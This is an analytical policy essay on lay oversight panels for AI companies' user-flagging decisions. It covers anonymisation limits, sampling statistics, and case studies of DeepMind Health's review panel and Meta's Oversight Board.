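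Chats contain even more personal information. OpenAI said in a court dispute covered by The Decoder that ChatGPT logs often run to over 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. Someone anonymising a table knows which columns to worry about. For example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex are together enough to single out about 87% of Americans. In a conversation, identifying details could appear in any sentence.

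For years, most anonymous people were safe because tracing them took too much work, but language models have made tracing cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and gave an AI agent a description of each person. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. When it offered a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

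Masking names does little to stop AI models from re-identifying people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had already identified, at least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

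These studies overstate the risk that a typical flagged user would be identified, because their subjects had a visible public life. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published and could verify matches for only 43 people, or 3.4%. A stranger probably couldn't identify the people in most of a panel's files either. A neighbour or classmate might, and after an arrest, news reports can supply details the file leaves out.

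The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) use three criteria to judge whether data is anonymous. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, nobody must be able to link it to information about the same person elsewhere, and it must not support a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. With only the names removed, the apprentice's file would probably fail all three. A file that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further.

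Under these guidelines, whether a file is anonymous can depend on who holds it. If a panel works on the company's behalf, the EDPB would judge the file from the company's position, and the company can look up the user. The file is then personal data, however carefully it has been edited. If the panel is independent, the EDPB would judge the file by what the panel's own members could find out. A confidentiality agreement helps only as a supplement to technical protection, because the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law.

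The draft also treats data as plainly personal if someone uses it to evaluate or influence a specific individual. A panel that could ask a company to lift a ban, or to call the police about someone, would seem to be doing this, so European data protection law would apply to everything it read. The panel could still operate legally, but the company would need a legal basis for showing it the files, and could not avoid the law by calling them "anonymised".

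### What a panel could not read, and what can stand in

A company cannot show a lay panel some material, however well it disguises the people in it. In the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material, and the law has no exemption for people reviewing a company's decisions. A panel therefore could not see the evidence behind OpenAI's largest published category of reports. It could instead read the record of how the company handled each case, including when software matched the image, whether a person confirmed the match and when the company sent its report. Specialists who may lawfully handle such images would have to check that the record is accurate.

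Instructions for making weapons pose a different problem, because a leak could help someone use them. The company could black out those passages and add an expert's note on how dangerous they are. Methods of getting around safeguards, which Anthropic withheld from its research partners, need similar treatment.

Users may object to a panel even if the law allows it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. A lay panel would add more outside readers, so a company would be wise to tell users about it before they start a chat.

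Invented cases could replace some real ones. Wen and Li asked 30 people to judge whether interviews were real or artificial, and they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. A company could use invented cases to train panel members, test whether they agree with one another, or debate a rule in public. It would have to make up the personal details as well, since models could trace Wen and Li's artificial interviews back to the people behind them. But invented cases could not show whether the company had decided its real cases well.

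A copyright lawsuit offers a partial model for sharing real cases. The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. OpenAI resisted and publicly attacked the demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), but Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million logs. She relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the recipients could do with them.

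OpenAI then removed too much. On 15 January 2026 Wang called the amount of redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). A lay panel would have no judge to turn to, so if the company does the redacting, the panel needs someone independent to compare some of the redacted files with the originals, and the right to have the redaction redone.

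A panel could read lightly generalised files in a closed room, without phones or internet access, which would stop members from pasting a file into a chatbot. Members could still recognise someone they know. To reduce that risk, they could declare where they live and work, so the company could give files from those places to other readers.

### How many files a panel would have to read

Suppose a share p of a company's decisions is wrong, and a panel reads n files picked at random. Each decision has a 1 − p chance of being correct, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

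| Files read | 5% of decisions wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A sample of 30 files is enough to reveal a common error but will probably miss a rare one. If each file is a 5,000-word chat, reading 300 would take one person about 100 hours at 250 words a minute. Ten panel members could divide the files and spend ten hours each, but then only one person would read each file.

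The formula gives the chance that a wrong decision is in the sample, but the panel still has to notice it. If members recognise only half of the errors they read, a 5% error rate is effectively 2.5%, and the chance of finding an error in 30 files drops from 79% to about 53%. Heavy redaction or a lack of technical knowledge could easily have this effect. For a value judgement, such as how much risk justifies a referral, there may be no agreed error to find, only a disagreement between the panel and the company.

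A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the panel reads 30 files and finds no errors, the company could still be getting up to about 9.5% of its decisions wrong, at 95% confidence. At that error rate, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). A company could therefore make 950 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and truthfully announce that independent reviewers had found none. If the panel recognises only half of the errors, the limit rises to about 19%.

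These figures assume that the pool is much larger than the sample. This may not hold for referrals, because OpenAI made only a little over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. If 200 files contained ten wrong decisions, a panel reading 30 would have an 81% chance of drawing at least one. The panel could also read all 200.

### Which files the panel draws from

A panel that read every referral would still not see the people the company should have referred but didn't. In the earlier hypothetical example, the company refers 109 of 10,000 flagged users, including nine of the ten future attackers. A panel that read only those 109 files would mostly see harmless people and might reasonably urge more caution about referrals. The tenth attacker is among the 9,891 people the company did not refer. If the panel also read 300 of those people's files, chosen at random, it would have about a 3% chance of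 reading the attacker's file.

The panel can improve its odds of seeing a missed attacker's file by concentrating on close calls. Suppose the company had investigated 200 of those people in depth before deciding against a referral, and the tenth attacker was one of them. Reading 100 of those files would give the panel a 50% chance of seeing the attacker's. Because close calls are not typical, the panel would need a separate random sample to estimate the company's overall error rate.

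A pool of all flagged accounts still leaves out people the software never flagged. Tamkin and colleagues looked for such gaps by having Claude score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then comparing the scores with Anthropic's flags. The system often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and it flagged only 31% of the conversations in one cluster of unconstrained role-play. It also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A panel could ask to read conversations on which the two methods disagree. Some blind spots would probably remain, since the company's own models do both the flagging and the scoring. A pool also depends on how staff label the files, and labels can mislead, as they do in police records.

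Random selection is the only method that lets a panel estimate an error rate, and it is the hardest for a company to steer. As a safeguard, the company could state how many files each pool holds before the panel draws any random numbers. However, the panel would spend most of its time on routine cases.

A company that chooses the files can pick difficult and instructive ones that random selection would seldom turn up. It can also leave out the embarrassing ones, and the panel would have no way to tell. The same dispute arose in the copyright case, where OpenAI wanted to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused, and a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026, so the news organisations got the whole sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright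 litigation*.

With complaint-led selection, the panel reads the cases that users bring to it. This works well for users banned by mistake, because they know what happened and have a reason to object. It works much less well for referrals, since someone visited by the police may never learn that an AI company referred them. If the company wrongly dismisses a flag, nobody complains, because the user is content and the person in danger doesn't know the conversation exists.

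## DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016 the AI company DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, launched a health division, DeepMind Health, to build software for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). At the same time, it announced an Independent Review Panel for the division and gave the panel's nine members something close to the right to ask for anything and publish what they found. When outsiders have those rights, it matters much less which files a company chooses to show them.

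The division's first product was Streams, a phone app for hospital staff. Kidneys can start to fail without causing symptoms, and the blood test that gives the first warning may go unread for hours or days. Streams alerted a doctor or nurse when a standard NHS formula indicated a problem. DeepMind developed the app with the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs a large London hospital. In late 2015 the Royal Free gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that the company could test the app. New Scientist criticised the deal in April 2016, and the transfer became the panel's most important issue.

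### The members and their powers

Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to journalists whenever they wished, according to the panel's first annual report (2017). They elected their own chair, set their own agenda and had their own secretariat. DeepMind provided £50,000 a year for the secretariat and for outside experts, whom the panel could hire without asking DeepMind. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. The panel's only obligation was to publish a report every year.

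Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the panel's members himself. He wanted people with relevant expertise and a reputation for integrity who would "yell at us". They included Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became chair; Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist. The members were unpaid and far from representative of the public.

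Whether the panel's members count as lay depends on the subject. Some knew a great deal about medicine, but the panel admitted that it could not assess the security of DeepMind's systems. Quartz reported that Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, said DeepMind should appoint a data protection specialist because the panel had none.

The members filled these gaps by hiring outside experts. Analysts from the security company First Base Technologies spent two weeks examining DeepMind's systems and visited its data centre. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, wrote an opinion on the Royal Free deal after reading the full contracts. Medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for British doctors, suggested specialists to judge whether DeepMind's kidney, eye and radiotherapy projects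 would help patients. The consultancy Hu-Tech studied how easily staff could use Streams. All this advice and the secretariat together cost less than £60,000, which an AI company could easily afford to spend on a lay panel.

The panel had no authority over the Royal Free, however, and did not discuss the transfer of records with the hospital. It saw the letters that DeepMind, the Royal Free and the regulators had sent each other, so it knew what the regulators were asking, but it could not question the hospital staff who had agreed to hand over the data.

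### The ruling on 1.6 million records

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the transfer for about a year. On 3 July 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act. In the ICO's press release, *Royal Free* (2017), commissioner Elizabeth Denham said patients would not reasonably have expected the hospital to use their information this way, and that the hospital should have been far more open with them.

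One defence of the transfer was that testing Streams counted as "direct care", so patients had given implied consent. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the ICO rejected this because somebody who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not expect an outside company to use their record to test a new app. The Royal Free had also failed to show that DeepMind needed 1.6 million records, and nobody had assessed the privacy risks before the project began.

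The law firm Mishcon de Reya's post *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) lists breaches of four of the Act's principles. The ICO could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000, but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, respect patients' confidentiality in future trials, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit.

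The ruling was against the Royal Free because the hospital was the "data controller", the body that decides what happens to the data. DeepMind was a "data processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. Wainman had already reached the same conclusion for the panel and had found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence.

The panel published its report two days after the ruling. It treated any legal fault in the testing as a matter for the Royal Free and declined to comment further. Its only formal concern about law and data governance was that the first agreement with the hospital had been unclear, a problem DeepMind and the Royal Free had already corrected. It did not ask why an app for one kidney condition needed five years of records on 1.6 million people. Members needed no legal training to ask that, and DeepMind was well placed to answer because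 it had built the app.

medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, had complained to regulators in June 2016 and was scathing about the report. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, accused the reviewers of choosing to "avoid looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". The group also insisted that DeepMind itself was breaking the law, which goes further than the ICO's ruling. Booth's complaint about what the panel had left out is harder to dismiss. The panel's explanation was that it had expected the regulators to finish first and did not want to prejudice their investigation. This is a reasonable excuse for saying little about the law, but a weaker one for not asking how much data the app needed.

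DeepMind was more critical of itself. On the day of the ruling, Suleyman and Dominic King, the division's clinical lead, admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that the company had been wrong not to publicise the project when it began. They wrote "We got that wrong" about having thought of DeepMind's work as technology for clinicians, when it should also have been accountable to patients and the public.

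New Scientist and medConfidential, and later Dame Fiona Caldicott, exposed the problem without any of the panel's access. Caldicott was the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality. Caldicott (2016) wrote to the Royal Free in December and sent Suleyman a copy. A leaked letter from her, made public the following May, called the legal basis of the transfer inappropriate, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017).

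Huppert, by contrast, had defended the company in July 2016, five months after the panel began. In an email to medConfidential on the panel's behalf, he wrote that DeepMind had shown "a clear commitment to the Caldicott Principles", the NHS rules on confidential information, and was willing to remain within the law. The ruling did not strictly contradict him, since it was against the hospital, but he had vouched for the company's conduct a year before the panel published its findings on it.

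The panel could not have prevented the transfer, because DeepMind received the records about three months before it announced the panel. The New Scientist article came only two months after the announcement, although Suleyman and King stressed that they had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism".

### How well the reviewers understood the work

At the press briefing on the first report, a journalist asked about DeepMind's use of AI on health data, and Burbidge replied that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. DeepMind had always maintained that the app used none, and a representative contacted Quartz afterwards to say that Burbidge may have been "misspeaking". DeepMind was right that the app used no AI. According to Royal Free London's summary of a later audit by the law firm Linklaters, Streams follows a simple decision tree used across the whole NHS.

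The panel as a group understood that Streams did not use machine learning or AI, and its written report correctly states this in two places. One member got it wrong when answering a question aloud. Quartz was too harsh in taking the mistake as a sign that even experienced people, after a year with special access, hadn't quite worked out where DeepMind used AI. A lay panel on AI misuse would face the same risk of error whenever its members talked to the press, and it could reduce that risk by letting them check technical answers with an expert first.

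In a more worrying exchange at the briefing, Huppert told journalists that DeepMind had originally hoped to use AI on NHS services but had stepped back because the health service's data was in worse shape than expected. He called this his "interpretation". When Quartz asked for more, Burbidge answered for the panel that it had never discussed with DeepMind how the company's plans for the Royal Free had changed. The company's reasons for wanting the data were central to the public argument. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* accused the company of giving contradictory accounts of its intentions. Nothing in the reviewers' terms stopped them from asking for the planning documents.

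The second annual report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) contains a subtler lapse. In it, DeepMind responded to the security weaknesses that First Base had found. It had limited how often a client could send requests at login, but was still planning to extend that limit to other parts of the system, wipe sensitive data from memory and remove an outdated encryption method. Directly beneath this reply, the panel wrote that DeepMind "has now dealt with these issues" and that another security audit was unnecessary that year. The remaining weaknesses were minor and the delay probably endangered nobody, but the panel either mistook planned repairs for finished ones or decided the difference didn't matter, and it did not explain which.

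### What DeepMind changed

In its reply to the first report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers*, the company listed 15 recommendations and rejected none, so its adoption rate was close to 100%. But it answered several by describing what it was already doing. The table traces some of the requests the panel and its experts made in 2017.

| Request in 2017 | Position by June 2018 | The panel's likely influence |
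|---|---|---|
| Publish all contracts with the public sector | DeepMind had published new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil | Small, since it was publishing contracts before the report came out |
| Consult the medical royal colleges early | DeepMind had met several of them | Large, since DeepMind said it did so in response to the reviewers' comments |
| Fix the 11 security weaknesses | Some fixes finished, others planned | Large, since the panel commissioned the audit that found them |
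| Warn staff when Streams loses its signal | DeepMind had developed an alert | Large |
| Improve the button asking "Will you see this person" | DeepMind had replaced a yes/no answer that staff could misread with three options | Large |
| Consider how hospitals might use Streams data to judge their staff | DeepMind answered that it had not designed Streams for this | None visible |
| Address public fears about links with Google | The panel still found a "very notable gap" | None visible |

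The changes to the app are the clearest evidence of the panel's influence, because they can be traced from an expert's recommendation to a different screen on a nurse's phone. The panel may also have influenced DeepMind in ways that left no record. DeepMind started publishing contracts after it appointed the reviewers, who may have encouraged this in private.

The panel judged that DeepMind's work with patients and the public had changed the most. By 2018 the company had held a series of events, drawn up values with the participants, and formed an online group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel had called for more public engagement, but the ICO's ruling came out the same week as the panel's report and added pressure for the same change, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

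The patient group was much closer to ordinary citizens than the panel, whose prominent members DeepMind had asked to check the company's conduct. The group advised on products and priorities, but it had no right to investigate anything, and DeepMind never gave it a part in those checks. Some of its members were unsure what they were there to do. The panel also found that the group lacked ethnic and social diversity, and that DeepMind paid its members in shop vouchers, which put poorer people at a disadvantage. DeepMind promised to address both problems.

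DeepMind fell behind on some of its promises. It had said it would launch the first steps of its Verifiable Data Audit, a tamper-resistant record of every use of patient data, before the end of 2017, but it was still building the tool in June 2018.

### The second report's questions about Google

The 2018 report was more demanding than the first. The panel drew up 12 principles for health technology companies, including ones on privacy, reasonable profit, competition and evidence. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year, and assessed itself against each one. In its answers, it mostly described good practice and admitted few failures.

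The reviewers were most uneasy about money and ownership. They could not find out how DeepMind Health would make a profit, because the company had not decided. They saw no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, but warned that people would suspect a hidden motive if DeepMind didn't explain itself. They also questioned a promise on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a DeepMind project on breast scans was going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel thought the storage was secure and did not object to it, but wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

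This is a good example of what intelligent outsiders can contribute. Comparing a public promise with a project plan took no technical skill, and a specialist who knew that companies routinely use Google's cloud might not have noticed that the plan appeared to conflict with the promise.

The panel then questioned whether DeepMind's promises would last. Many went beyond what the law required, so a new chief executive or Google's parent company, Alphabet, could abandon them. The panel urged DeepMind to find ways to prevent this.

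DeepMind replied the same day. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. He also cited the contracts that legally bound DeepMind to use patient data only on hospitals' instructions, but the panel had asked about the promises that no contract covered.

### Pay, notice and appointments

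The panel's terms of work had also changed by 2018. In its first report, the panel had complained that unpaid work was unsustainable for members whose employers would not donate their time. It considered asking a charitable foundation to pay members, which would have been more independent, but worried that people would ask why a third party should save DeepMind money. It preferred a fee from DeepMind, provided it came with fixed terms of office and "more independent appointment".

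The two sides agreed on £6,157 a year for each member, the standard pay of a non-executive director in the NHS, with a suggested extra payment for the chair. Members could give the money to charity and had to attend at least three of the four meetings each year. The sum is too small to have influenced the judgment of someone like the editor of The Lancet.

The panel did not get the independent appointments. Under the new terms, which it agreed to, the chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate new members together, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Members would be appointed for one year, with a suggested maximum of three, although the panel had complained in 2017 that a year was too short to understand the work. Reviewers who need renewal every year have some reason to avoid annoying the company.

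DeepMind also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything the reviewers wanted to publish outside the annual report, so that it could respond. This gave the company no veto, but it weakened the reviewers' original freedom to speak "however and whenever we wish". A reviewer who discovered something urgent would have had to wait a week to warn the public or break the agreement.

There is no evidence that DeepMind ever blocked a nominee or tried to delay a statement, but there is some that the panel was friendly towards the company. Huppert told Kahn (2018), in *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, that DeepMind was "doing an excellent job overall", although his panel had just asked whether anyone could rely on its promises. This friendliness need not have come from money. The panel had acknowledged in 2017 that DeepMind would not have granted such wide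 access without trusting the reviewers to behave responsibly, so open hostility could have cost them the access they depended on. However, the panel's questions became sharper over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the company were gradually capturing it.

### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that it was transferring DeepMind Health to Google, which would help it offer Streams to more hospitals. Research Professional News reported that the transfer also ended the panel. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, a company spokesperson said the panel had been a structure for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort.

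That reason explains why the panel would have had to change, but not why it had to close. Google could have added members from other countries or kept the panel for its British contracts, which were still running, but nothing obliged it to do either. The panel depended on a simple pledge and a yearly budget. Meta later put the money for its Oversight Board into a separate trust, which makes that board harder to abolish.

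The reviewers had complained in June that DeepMind's owners could decide to end its voluntary commitments. The panel was one of those commitments, and it lasted less than three years.

A DeepMind spokesperson said that its contracts with hospitals were still in force and unchanged, and that the hospitals would continue to make all decisions about patient data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*. The ICO expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. So the legal protections remained after the panel ended, but the voluntary ones, such as the yearly assessment against the 12 principles, lost the body that was meant to check them. It is unclear whether the reviewers ever published the "lessons learned" report they were expected to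 produce.

In July 2019 the ICO confirmed that the Royal Free had done everything it had promised after the ruling, and said the ICO had no outstanding concerns about Streams. That September the health team formally joined Google, and the Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health UK to replace those with DeepMind. The panel had read the earlier contracts in full, but it no longer existed and so could not compare them with the new ones.

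## Meta's Oversight Board

DeepMind's panel disappeared when Google reorganised the business around it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, made its Oversight Board much harder to remove. The board has its own staff and trust fund, and it can overrule Meta on whether a post stays up. In 2026 several of its members urged AI companies to copy it.

### Experts with power over single posts

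Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and public anger about hate speech on the platform during the killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users can bring a case after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. Members check Meta's decision against its published rules and those rules against international human rights law, then publish their reasons.

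If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must answer each recommendation within 60 days but may reject it.

In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a Board member and constitutional law professor, recalls that members feared Hun Sen would throw Facebook out of the country. Meta still removed the video, but it refused the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

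The Oversight Board is not a lay panel. In July 2026 it had 20 members, and its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes them all as experts. One founding member would like the Board to have fewer lawyers and more young people, content creators and everyday users (*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, Just Security).

Yet a layperson could spot many of the mistakes the Board corrects. Yoshino calls a lot of them "knuckleheaded". In a case from Nigeria, three moderators reviewed a video that exposed the faces of men who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and left it up although it broke four of Meta's rules. In a Polish case, a post combined a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a joke about curtains that hang themselves. An ordinary Polish speaker would probably have understood the post sooner than a foreign law professor.

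### What Meta told the Board about cross-check

The Board sends Meta questions but has no right to search Meta's records. The Board's bylaws allow Meta to decline questions on grounds such as technical difficulty, legal privilege, privacy and safety, and Meta decides whether one of those grounds applies.

In the Board's most prominent case, Facebook withheld some of the information the Board requested. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and asked the Board to review the suspension. The Board sent 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. One of the refused questions was about how the design of Facebook's news feed had affected the number of people who saw Trump's posts.

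The Board also asked whether Facebook had handled Trump's accounts through its ordinary moderation process. Facebook mentioned cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before moderators could remove them, only after this question. It said the programme covered a small number of decisions. In its ruling that May, the Board recommended publishing cross-check's error rates alongside those of ordinary moderation, and Facebook replied that it could not feasibly track them.

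In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that some were in effect exempt from the rules. The next month, the Board publicly complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook conceded that its reference to a small number of decisions could be misleading, gave the Board more documents and asked it for a formal opinion on the programme.

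The Board published the opinion in December 2022, with 32 recommendations. It had found that rule-breaking posts by users on the cross-check lists could stay up for days while staff carried out additional reviews, and most people see a post during that time. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement. Meta then changed how it draws up and audits the lists. According to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, Meta also reduced delays. For 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, it took 96% less time to reach a decision than in the previous half-year.

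Early in 2021, the Board asked a good question but could not check the answer. It also made a sensible recommendation on error rates, which Facebook rejected without the public learning how big the programme was. That changed only after an employee leaked information. Once the Board had the documents, it questioned Meta at length and proposed detailed changes that Meta had to respond to, neither of which the newspaper could do.

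A lay panel at an AI company could end up in the same position. Members might ask how the company handles flagged accounts and get a truthful description of the ordinary procedure that leaves out the exceptions. They would be better protected if they could interview staff, receive documents from employees in confidence and demand a list of every procedure that departs from the usual one. DeepMind's reviewers were at least able to send in their own security experts.

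### The first look at disabled accounts

An AI company's usual penalty is to ban the user, and the Board could not review bans until 2026. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Board member Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. He constantly hears from users who cannot find out why they lost theirs. Most of the disabled accounts are probably fake, but even a tiny error rate among the rest would affect many people.

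The Oversight Board's first case about accounts concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) lists the case as selected on 20 January 2026 and decided on 4 June. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. She complained to Meta employees she knew. When they first forwarded her complaint, reviewers removed a sexual insult but missed the threats. When they forwarded it again, reviewers found the threats and permanently disabled the account.

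In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed with the ban but was alarmed by what happened before it. Someone without friends at Meta would have had no way to get the threats reviewed. Meta's rules for users were also confusing. One Meta web page said users could lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another said ten. On Instagram, Meta had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing the account. Staff had only broad factors, such as "user behavior and recent activity", for deciding whether a threat was "egregious" enough for an immediate ban.

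Laypeople could have found most of these problems. Comparing two web pages takes patience, as does noticing that a ban on live video barely affects someone who posts threatening pictures. They could not have done the legal analysis, but the Board's main criticisms do not depend on it.

Meta answered every question the Board asked in this case, a clear improvement on 2021. But Meta also chose the case and picked five posts from a year of violations for the Board to examine. The ban was easy to defend, and one correct decision is almost no evidence about Meta's other decisions. To Meta's credit, the case also included Meta's own embarrassing failure to act on death threats.

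The evidence of wrongful bans came from public comments. More than 750 people and organisations sent them, most of them users who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The Board could not investigate these complaints, because its charter does not let it hear appeals from people who have lost an account. Some commenters may be lying, and the Board had no power to draw a random sample of bans to find out how common such mistakes are.

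The journalist also gave the Board a statement, alleging that the account's owner had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board used her statement to judge how credible the threats were. A panel reading anonymised chats would rarely have this kind of evidence, because it could not contact the people a user had threatened. The Board left some of her details out of the published decision for her safety, so readers have to take part of its reasoning on trust, as they would with any panel that published summaries of confidential files.

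Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles instead of formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer within 60 days. On 2 December the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced that the Board would also review an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Events can also move faster than the Board's cases. When Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account caused concern in October, the Oversight Board (2026) responded with a public statement from its co-chairs.

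### Testing the 75% figure

Meta and the Board both publish flattering counts of the Board's influence. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025. But a response can be a refusal, so this number measures only whether Meta kept its promise to reply.

The Board's own report states that Meta has "implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), are more careful in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, writing that Meta has adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part", by the Board's count. A recommendation that Meta carried out only in small part can therefore count the same as one it carried out fully.

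The Board tries to verify what Meta tells it. Its data team asks for proof and publishes its own assessment of each recommendation in an online tracker. However, one of the tracker's categories puts changes that Meta reports without publishing proof in the same group as work that Meta says it was already doing. That category may therefore include changes that never happened, as well as work that would have happened without the Board.

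Individual recommendations show how much the evidence varies.

| What the Board recommended | What Meta did | Evidence of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop treating an Iranian protest slogan against the supreme leader as a death threat | Allowed it during the protests | 29% more Instagram posts with the slogan, on the same accounts |
| Stop automatically removing the Arabic word "shaheed" ("martyr") near the names of banned people and groups | Carried out most of the advice | 19.5% more widely viewed daily posts with the word, measured by the Board's own staff |
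| Clear the delays in cross-check | Sped up the reviews | Meta's figures |
| Create a way of judging its work during elections | Reported in June 2025 that it had done so | The Board had not yet seen it in use |
| List all the exceptions to its rules in one place | Was still assessing whether it could | None |
| Publish data on how accurately it enforces its rule on violent threats | Has not published it | None |

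The "shaheed" change is the best evidence here. The word had led to more removals than any other word on Meta's platforms, the Board had recommended a specific change, and the Board's own staff measured what happened afterwards. But they compared posts before and after the change, and news from the Middle East could also have led people to use the word more.

Meta told the Board it had finished the election framework. The Board called this a positive step but admitted that it could not assess the result, so it would be premature to count the framework as implemented. The missing accuracy data is a worse sign for a panel that wanted to review enforcement, because that data would show whether the mistakes the Board found in its cases were isolated.

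Yoshino's example of the Board's influence is the labelling of AI-generated content. He says Meta was "shockingly" not labelling manipulated media until the Board pointed this out in a case about an altered video of President Biden. The timing suggests the Board played a smaller role. It published that decision on 5 February 2024, and the next day Meta announced that it would label AI images made with other companies' tools. Meta had almost certainly planned this before the decision, and it already labelled realistic images from its own generator. The Board probably did influence the changes Meta made that April, when it extended its labels to more video and audio and moved away from removing such material, citing the Board's advice.

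Some of the Board's influence does not appear in the count. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, told Frazier and colleagues that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the Board later came to value it because it did hard thinking for the policy team. That could mean the Board changed how Meta's staff think. It could also mean the Board became useful to Meta and grew closer to the company than a watchdog might want to be.

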